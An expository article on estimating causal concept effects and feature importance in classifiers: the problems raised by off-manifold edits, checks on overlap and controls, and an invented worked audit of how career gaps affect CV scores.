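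The forests do respond to the irrelevant feature in those corners, so shuffling correctly shows how they would score the shuffled rows. It is misleading only as a description of the formula that generated the data.

Extrapolation can also produce absurd numbers in real data. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a regression with interaction terms on Boston house prices. Shuffling the zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to preserve the features' usual relationships, the increase fell to about 0.72 with one method and 54 with another. Extrapolation made little difference for a random forest on the same data.

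Restricting the shuffling also changes what the analyst measures. The result is the importance of only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. In the ten-feature simulation, the true importance of a correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula is still 1. When cars and roads always appear together, each perfectly predicts the other, so the importance of each is zero.

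In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more careful version of the objection for text. They concede that replacing words in an input unambiguously causes the change in a given model's output, and that a model with the altered input in its training distribution would be a different model. They argue, however, that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model has learned the sentiment of single words, and an analyst tests it by replacing a word with a blank symbol that never occurred in training. The model's output for the blank comes largely from its starting weights and training settings, so the measured importance of every word depends on them too.

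Hase and colleagues address this by adding inputs with missing words to the training data. This made the models up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on such inputs, but reduced their accuracy on ordinary ones by 0.7 points. It doesn't help an auditor who has to examine an existing classifier. It is also a problem for measuring concept effects, because the developer has to label the new inputs. If these are generated pictures of cars without roads, for example, the classifier will learn whatever effect their labels imply.

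Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that off-manifold tests can miss a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The usual off-manifold measure of sex's importance fell to zero, while an on-manifold measure stayed about the same. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a network can use those instead, and changing only the entry for sex won't show that it does so.

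### The case for changing the inputs anyway

Frye and colleagues use the Shapley value, which takes the gap between the output for one input and the average output, and divides it among the input's features. Calculating it requires the average output when only some features are known. The off-manifold version draws the unknown features from the whole data set, so it can produce a car without a road. The on-manifold version draws them only from inputs that share the known features.

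The formula 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.5Z gives a picture with both a car and a road a score of 0.8. The average score is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.3 to divide between the car and the road.

| Unknown features come from | Car | Road |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Pictures that share the known feature | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The on-manifold shares would be the same for a classifier that ignored cars and scored 0.2 + 0.6Z. Janzing and colleagues make this objection with their function that returns the first of two identical inputs. The on-manifold version gives half of the credit to the second input, which the function doesn't use. They argue that because a program's inputs cause its output, the right calculation sets some inputs and leaves the others at their natural distribution, even if the resulting combinations never occur.

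They support this with experiments on linear functions, where each feature's correct contribution is known, and the off-manifold version comes closer to it. But a linear function behaves the same way far from the data as near it, so these experiments could not reveal the problem Hooker and Mentch describe.

Frye and colleagues also support their view with an experiment that has a known answer. They simulated points with 20 features that normally agree with each other, apart from noise. In 1% of the points, five features took the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it ranked those five features as the most important. Off-manifold explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two-thirds with the most noise. On-manifold explanations were wrong much less often. Frye and colleagues judge explanations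 here by what makes a point an outlier in the data, whereas Janzing and colleagues judge them by the formula inside the model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional (off-manifold) and on-manifold feature importance depends on the purpose. Their example of being "true to the model" is a bank's loan decisions. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by importance, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. Following the interventional rankings lowered the predicted risk much faster. The on-manifold version assigned importance to correlated features that the model did not use, and changing those did not affect the prediction.

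Their example of being "true to the data" is a search for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The on-manifold version found more of the 40, because the model often used just one gene from a correlated group and the on-manifold version spread the credit to the rest. The interventional version did about as well when applied to a different kind of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, and it took seconds, compared with six hours for the on-manifold calculation.

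The CaCE is defined by an intervention, so an auditor who wants to estimate it has to follow Janzing and colleagues. On-manifold importance avoids the missing combinations by measuring an association, as the plain difference does. That association is still worth reporting if the concern is that women get lower scores, whatever the reason, as with the adjusted census model.

The objections limit what an auditor can conclude from off-manifold scores. If people will submit such inputs, as applicants might when trying to trick a hiring model, the scores show directly how the classifier will respond. Otherwise, the scores may reflect little more than chance in training. A developer can check this by training the classifier several times from different starting weights. If the effect varies widely between runs while the scores of natural inputs barely change, the training data did not determine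 the effect.

### Unnatural edits of images, texts and activations

With images, an edit that leaves the manifold may change the score without changing the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that such an edit produces an adversarial example, an input altered in a way that fools the network but means little to a person. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), edits with a fixed step size of 1 or less barely changed the picture, while those with 5 or more left the manifold. The paper's method instead adapts the step size to the picture.

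One rival method in that paper paints masks and textures on faces. It scores well on standard measures of edit quality because the same patterns also cause errors in the other networks that compute those measures. Testing whether a classifier becomes more accurate after training on the edited pictures avoids this problem, since meaningless patterns don't improve its accuracy. Agreement between several networks is therefore weak evidence that an edit changed the concept.

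Editing text can produce nonsense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether language models' explanations help people predict their behaviour, criticises edits that are irrelevant or unlike natural data, such as a question about whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The study instead takes its altered inputs from real data sets. These inputs are realistic but usually differ from the original in several features, so an auditor who wanted the effect of one concept would have to adjust for the others.

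Another way to keep inputs realistic is to let other properties change along with the concept. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator that lets users switch concepts on and off while preserving the correlations between features. If it adds a road whenever someone switches on "car", the picture looks natural, but the measured effect is a total effect only if cars cause roads, as they do in the illustrator's pictures.

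Edits inside a network can also produce states unlike any that natural inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each value occurs in natural states. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods produce unnatural states in practice. They call this harmless if the difference has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it activates routes through the network that natural inputs do not use. Whether an edit is harmless or pernicious can depend on what the analyst wants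 to conclude from it.

### Detecting off-manifold inputs

The most direct test is to train a second classifier to tell real inputs from generated ones. If a strong classifier with enough training examples can't do better than guessing, the generated inputs are probably realistic. Success is harder to interpret, because the second classifier may be detecting a trace of the generator's image compression that doesn't affect the audited classifier. To check for this, real images can be passed through the generator without changing the concept. If the second classifier detects those just as easily, it is probably detecting the generator's traces and not the new combination of the concept value with the other features. If that combination never occurs in the real data, a good second classifier will always succeed, which only confirms the lack of overlap.

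A likelihood score measures how probable an input is according to a model of natural inputs. It can flag a strange sentence, but longer texts have lower likelihoods, and very plain images can have high ones even if the training data contain nothing like them. A model trained on the auditor's data also can't show what data the audited classifier was trained on.

People easily notice when a graduation date comes before a birth date, but they can miss pixel patterns that completely change a classifier's score. They may also reject a clumsy picture that the classifier handles well, or accept a picture of a car on a beach because they have seen cars on beaches, even though the classifier's training data contains no such pictures.

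Hase and colleagues measured the problem by its effect on the classifier's accuracy. They removed the same words from each text in five ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of removal. One sentiment classifier was up to 10.45 points less accurate when the words were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with the blank symbol. An auditor can similarly make the same concept edit with several generators and compare the classifier's scores. Large differences show that the editing method matters, although similar scores could still share an error.

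Even a perfect measure of unnaturalness would not show which inputs give misleading results. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this for edits inside language models. They gave four models extra pathways that were inactive on all the test sentences but could become active when someone edited the model's internal state. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had worked only because of these pathways.

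They then checked whether the distance between an edited state and the nearest natural states identified those edits. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad edit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two such distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others. These distances did not score above 0.62 on any task.

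Liu and Chen's own detector forces each unit later in the network to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units outside their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most but not all of these cases.

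The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one editing method on a grammar task. That model had no planted pathway, so these edits are only candidates for misleading ones. The experiments concern internal states, but an auditor should expect a similar problem with edited pictures and texts, because a classifier may process an edited input abnormally even when it is close to natural inputs.

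### Asking a question that the data can answer

An auditor who doesn't trust the off-manifold scores can ask a different question. How much this helps depends on which combinations are missing from the data. Suppose half of the street pictures contain a road, 80% of those also contain a car, and no picture contains a car without a road. The observed scores are 0.8 with both, 0.7 with only a road and 0.2 with neither. The table compares this collection with the one in which cars and roads always appear together.

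| Question | Only cars without roads are missing | Cars and roads always together |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in all pictures | −0.05 to 0.45 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Effect in pictures with a road | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Effect in pictures with a car | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Effect in all pictures, if neither a car nor a road ever lowers the score | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Effect in all pictures, if the effects of cars and roads add up | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

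Restricting the estimate to pictures with a road gives an exact answer in the first collection, but that answer doesn't cover the roadless half. In real data, the group left after such a restriction can be very small and hard to describe, as it would have been for Neubrander and colleagues' health reviews.

Estimating the effect in pictures with a car requires less overlap, because it only involves removing existing cars. Here that effect equals the effect in pictures with a road, because a car always adds 0.1 when there is a road. If cars added more on motorways than on other roads and were also more common there, the effect in pictures with a car would be the larger of the two.

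The auditor can also ask what would happen if the concept became somewhat more common. Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Stochastic Intervention for Causal Inference via Reinforcement Learning*, replace each propensity score p with

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the concept by δ. Duong and colleagues describe δ = 1.5 as a 50% higher dose, but it raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.6. A probability of 0 or 1 does not change, so the intervention never requires a combination that does not occur.

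In the first collection, doubling the odds raises the share of road pictures with a car from 0.8 to about 0.889. The average score rises by

0.5 × (0.889 − 0.8) × 0.1 ≈ 0.004

The increase is small because only about 4.4% of all pictures gain a car. For each of those pictures it is 0.1.

Duong and colleagues still assume overlap, and their estimator divides by p. The effect they estimate doesn't need that assumption, because the ratio q/p equals δ/(δp + 1 − p), which stays finite as p approaches 0. Ignorability is still necessary. If cars and roads always appear together, every propensity score is 0 or 1. The intervention then changes nothing and its effect is zero for any δ, so an auditor should not report the zero as evidence that the classifier ignores cars.

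The last two rows of the table keep the original question and add an assumption about the missing scores. In *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) work out exactly when such assumptions are enough to identify the effect. Roughly, the assumptions must not allow two explanations that agree on everything observable but imply different average outcomes. They can be enough even without any overlap if they link the treated outcomes to the untreated ones, for example when everyone above a cutoff gets a treatment and nobody below it does.

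Additivity passes this test in the first collection. The score with only a road shows that a car adds 0.1 when there is a road, and additivity implies that it adds the same amount in pictures without a road. In the second collection, additivity fixes only the sum of the two effects, at 0.6. A car effect of 0.1 with a road effect of 0.5 fits as well as 0.6 with 0, so the range is no narrower than with no assumption. Assuming that neither a car nor a road ever lowers the score sounds weaker, but it narrows the range to between 0 and 0.6, because both missing scores must then lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

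## Testing the assumptions and reporting what survives

If a collection has no pictures of cars away from roads, an auditor can't use it to test whether the effects of cars and roads are additive. Other assumptions have consequences that the auditor can check.

### What a test can refute

Epidemiologists can check overlap directly against the data, but not consistency or ignorability, according to *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*. Those two assumptions concern outcomes that nobody observed. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* calls even the overlap check partial. The check can reveal only missing combinations of recorded properties.

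An auditor can test more when the classifier is frozen. Scoring several wordings can refute the assumption that wording doesn't matter, and comparing the lengths of rewrites can cast doubt on the double rewrite's assumption that errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Passing either test is weaker evidence for the assumption than failing it is against it.

Some choices can only be justified by argument. The photographer's and the illustrator's pictures are identical as data, so testing them can't show whether to hold the road fixed. Tests also can't show that a list of adjustment variables is complete, or whether parental leave is part of the concept of sex. A report should at least state such assumptions, but many don't. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that only seven mentioned or checked all three conditions, while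 54 never mentioned overlap.

### A concept that must matter and one that should not

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests of the image generator behind their estimates. One measures the effect of the label that the classifier is trained to recognise, which must have a strong effect. The other measures the effect of a concept that should have none, such as a label assigned to each picture by coin toss.

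They ran both tests on the coloured digits. For the label test, the generator turned each digit into other digits, and they averaged the absolute changes in the classifier's ten class probabilities. Turning a 3 into an 8 can at most lower the probability of "3" from 1 to 0 and raise that of "8" from 0 to 1. These changes total 2, so the average over ten classes is at most 0.2. The measured effect was 0.152, while the coin-toss label had an estimated effect of 0.003.

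Goyal and colleagues count both results as passes, but they warn that passing does not show that an estimate is correct. Failing suggests that it is probably substantially wrong. The figure of 0.152 is hard to interpret even though it passes. It may fall a quarter short because the classifier is unsure about some digits, or because the generator changes them incompletely. If the generator's changes are incomplete, estimates of other concepts' effects are probably too small as well.

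### A biased estimate that passes both tests

Both tests can also miss confounding. In this invented example, a bicycle detector gives a street photograph the score

0.1 + 0.1C + 0.3Z + 0.4B

where C, Z and B are 1 if the picture contains a car, a road and a bicycle. As before, 80% of pictures with a car contain a road, compared with 20% of those without one. Half of the pictures contain a bicycle, regardless of cars and roads. Nobody has labelled the roads, and the auditor's generator perfectly reproduces whatever usually accompanies a label.

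| Concept | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Bicycle (the label itself) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coin-toss label | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp post | 0 | 0.22 |

The estimate for cars is almost three times too large because the generator adds roads along with the cars. It still passes both tests because neither bicycles nor coin tosses are related to roads.

Estimating the effect of lamp posts would have revealed the error. The detector doesn't respond to them, but in this example they are as strongly associated with roads as cars are. When the generator adds a lamp post, it therefore also adds roads, and with them some cars, so the estimated effect is 0.22 when the true effect is zero.

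### Controls that share the bias

Epidemiologists call a variable like the lamp post a negative control. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for using one to detect bias. It must have no causal link to the outcome (or to the exposure, if the control is a different outcome), and it must be subject to the same biases as the variable of interest. A coin-toss label meets only the first condition, so it may expose a programming mistake but can't detect confounding by roads.

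*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, describes a good control from a study of Russian television in Ukraine. Precincts with better reception of Russian news voted more often for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so anyway. The researchers therefore looked at reception of Russian sports channels, which should depend on similar geography but does not expose viewers to political news. It did not predict support for pro-Russian parties.

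Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show how much such a test can teach. Let p₀ be the probability that the control fails when the main analysis is sound, and p₁ the probability that it fails when the analysis is biased. Then

pass: the odds that the analysis is sound are multiplied by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)

fail: the odds are multiplied by p₀/p₁

A control that uses a coin-toss label might fail by chance 5% of the time, whether or not roads confound the comparison. Its result therefore doesn't change the odds that the comparison is unconfounded. If a control fails with probability p₀ = 0.05 without confounding and p₁ = 0.8 with it, passing multiplies those odds by 4.75 and failing divides them by 16.

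Even a control that shares the bias can mislead. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that opposing biases can cancel, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main analysis. Suppose the share of pictures with a road differed by only 0.1, instead of 0.6, between pictures with and without lamp posts. The estimated effect of lamp posts would then be about 0.04, which an auditor could dismiss as noise, although the estimate for cars would still be 0.18 too high. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result. They also cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which 43.5% did not name the bias they were looking for and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

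The hardest part is usually finding a concept that is certain to have no effect. For a classifier, an auditor can use any part of a document that the software deletes before scoring. Reber and colleagues' test with vowels and typos, which the single rewrite failed and the double rewrite passed, is a control that is nearly as good.

An auditor can also keep the concept and replace the classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running explanation methods on networks with random weights to see whether they still find something to explain. This test is less suitable for concept effects, because a random network's output may well change when a car is added to an image. A better control is a short program that scores only the education section of a CV, since a career gap elsewhere on the CV cannot affect its score. If the estimated effect of the gap is not zero, the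 rewriting must have altered the education section.

Negative controls are poor at detecting errors that shrink an effect, because an effect of zero stays at zero. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls, which have a known effect, may work better here. A generator that makes only half of each requested change would pass every negative control but recover only about half of a known effect.

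### Signs of failure and the cost of each remedy

| Condition | Sign of failure | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is well defined | Different wordings get clearly different scores | Split the concept, or report the average with its weights and range | A narrower concept, or a result for one generating process |
| The adjustment variables are sufficient | A null control that shares the bias has an effect | Label more properties, or bound the bias from omitted ones | Less overlap, or a range instead of a number |
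| Both concept values occur | Propensity scores are near 0 or 1 | Restrict the inputs, or study a small shift in how common the concept is | An answer to a different question |
| Rewriting errors cancel | The two rewrites differ in length, style or facts | Reject bad rewrites and adjust for measured differences | Fewer texts, and possibly less overlap |
| Generated inputs are realistic | A detector flags them, or the editing method changes the result | Use another generator, or only realistic inputs | More work, or a narrower group |

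A null control can fail for several of these reasons, so the auditor has to look at the inputs to find out which remedy applies.

### A worked audit: career gaps on a CV

A company uses a classifier to score CVs for an office job on a scale from 0 to 1, and an auditor wants to know how a career gap affects the scores of all applicants. The auditor has a log of 10,000 scored CVs, of which 2,000 show a gap between jobs, and can run the classifier on new CVs. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

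*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, and the answers from all ten leaned towards yes. A model could give that answer and still score a CV lower because of a gap, so asking models about gaps would not measure how a gap affects their scores.

The auditor defines the intervention as replacing continuous employment with an unexplained twelve-month gap between the two most recent jobs. Shortening a job to make room for the gap would reduce the applicant's experience, so the auditor moves the earlier jobs and the graduation back by a year, which makes the applicant look a year older. The auditor treats parental leave and illness as separate concepts because they also reveal something about sex or health. To check that the description is specific enough, two people apply it to the same 50 CVs, and they produce the same dates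 for 48.

The next thing to test is the wording, because it can change a model's decisions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote CVs for 102 invented candidates in five forms, such as bullet points, continuous prose and text with layout errors. Six small open language models scored each CV separately. Changing both CVs in a pair to the same new form changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model, although the qualifications stayed the same. These figures overstate how often the new form made the better candidate lose. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so a tiny change in score could break a tie, and some changes corrected an earlier mistake.

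In the log, 200 CVs list several jobs in a table, so a program can change the dates without altering anything else. The auditor tries four versions of the gap on each:

- dates alone: −0.04 on average
- "Career break": −0.05
- "Not in employment": −0.06
- "Time away from work": −0.05

The auditor had decided beforehand to treat the versions as one concept if their averages differed by no more than 0.03. They differ by 0.02, which is within that limit. From here on, the auditor uses each version equally often, which gives an average effect of −0.05 on these 200 CVs.

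In the whole log, CVs with a gap have a mean score of 0.54 and the others 0.525. This difference may reflect experience rather than a benefit from gaps, because applicants with a gap have all had at least two jobs and experienced applicants score higher. When comparing existing CVs, the auditor therefore holds fixed years of experience, education, number of jobs and type of most recent job. A second person labels a sample of the CVs and agrees with the original labels on 97% of them.

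The overlap check then fails. A model predicts from these four properties how likely each CV is to show a gap. The probability lies between 0.12 and 0.61 for 7,000 CVs, so only 70% of the log has overlap. The other 3,000 applicants have had only one job and cannot have a gap between jobs, so collecting more CVs would not help. Generating the missing CVs with a language model doesn't work either. In a trial with 100 one-job CVs, the model adds a second employer to 71 of them, which also changes the applicant's experience.

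The auditor therefore narrows the question to applicants with at least two jobs. As *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns, such a restriction changes what a study estimates, so the auditor has to name the group in the report. In this group, CVs with a gap average 0.54 and those without average 0.60, a difference of −0.06. Holding the other labelled properties fixed shrinks the difference to −0.045. With σ = 0.1 and ν = 2.35, the omitted-variable bound allows an error of about 0.035 in either direction if unlabelled properties explain a quarter of the remaining variation in scores and increase ν² by 9%. The effect would then lie between −0.08 and −0.01.

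The auditor uses the double rewrite to get a more precise answer. Most CVs also mention dates in running text, so a language model must edit them. Chen and Xiao used a program to reject any CV that had lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill, and 505 of their 510 versions passed. The auditor applies a similar filter, which rejects 30 of 1,430 CVs because a rewrite changed a job or qualification.

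| Original CV | Number | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1,000 | −0.022 | −0.052 |
| Gap | 400 | −0.075 | −0.045 |
| All | 1,400 | −0.037 | −0.050 |

The single-rewrite estimates differ so much because the language model also polishes the prose, which adds 0.03 to the score. The double-rewrite estimate is −0.050, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to −0.044. Rewrites with and without a gap have nearly the same average length (412 and 409 words), so length provides no evidence that the errors depend on the direction of the rewrite.

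To check whether the rewrites look natural, the auditor trains a detector to tell them from real CVs and sets it to flag 5% of the real ones. It flags 14% of the rewrites with a gap and 13% of those without, so it is probably detecting the language model's style. Leaving out every CV with a flagged rewrite changes the estimate only to −0.048.

The positive control uses a bookkeeping certificate that the job requires. A program deletes only the certificate from the 200 CVs with tables, which lowers the score by 0.30. The double rewrite gives an estimate of 0.28 for the same CVs, or 93% of the known effect, which is above the 90% minimum the auditor set in advance.

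For the null control, the language model adds and removes a gap in the applicant's volunteering record. The company's software deletes that section before scoring, so the true effect is zero. The model gets almost the same instruction as for a career gap, though, and can make the same kinds of changes elsewhere. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.002, within the limits of ±0.01 that the auditor had set. Comparing the originals with a single rewrite that adds the gap gives an estimate of 0.03, which is outside those limits.

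This control would miss an apologetic tone in the model's descriptions of gaps, because the software deletes the apology about volunteering but the one about the career gap still reaches the classifier. The auditor also runs the double rewrite for career gaps on the 200 CVs with tables and gets −0.05, the same as with the program's exact edits. An apologetic tone could still matter in the other CVs, where the model has more prose to rewrite.

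### Two reports on the same numbers

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating the quantity of interest, the interventions it refers to, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot rule out. In their example, researchers make a language model refuse requests by editing its internal state. The experiment can show that the edit changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the mechanism behind refusal.

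A report on the career-gap audit could overclaim in a similar way:

> The classifier discriminates against people who take career breaks and cuts their chances of getting an interview by 5%.

The auditor measured scores, not interviews, and how many applicants lose an interview depends on the company's cutoff. "People who take career breaks" includes parents on leave and applicants with one job, whom the audit did not cover. Whether the penalty is discrimination depends on whether a gap is a fair reason to mark someone down, which none of the checks address. The numbers support this instead:

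> For applicants with at least two jobs, adding an unexplained twelve-month gap between the two most recent ones lowers the score by about 0.05 on average (95% interval 0.044 to 0.056), with experience and qualifications unchanged. In a test of four wordings on 200 CVs, the average drop ranged from 0.04 to 0.06. The estimate assumes that the language model's other changes had the same average effect whether it added or removed the gap. The control tests support this assumption but cannot prove it.
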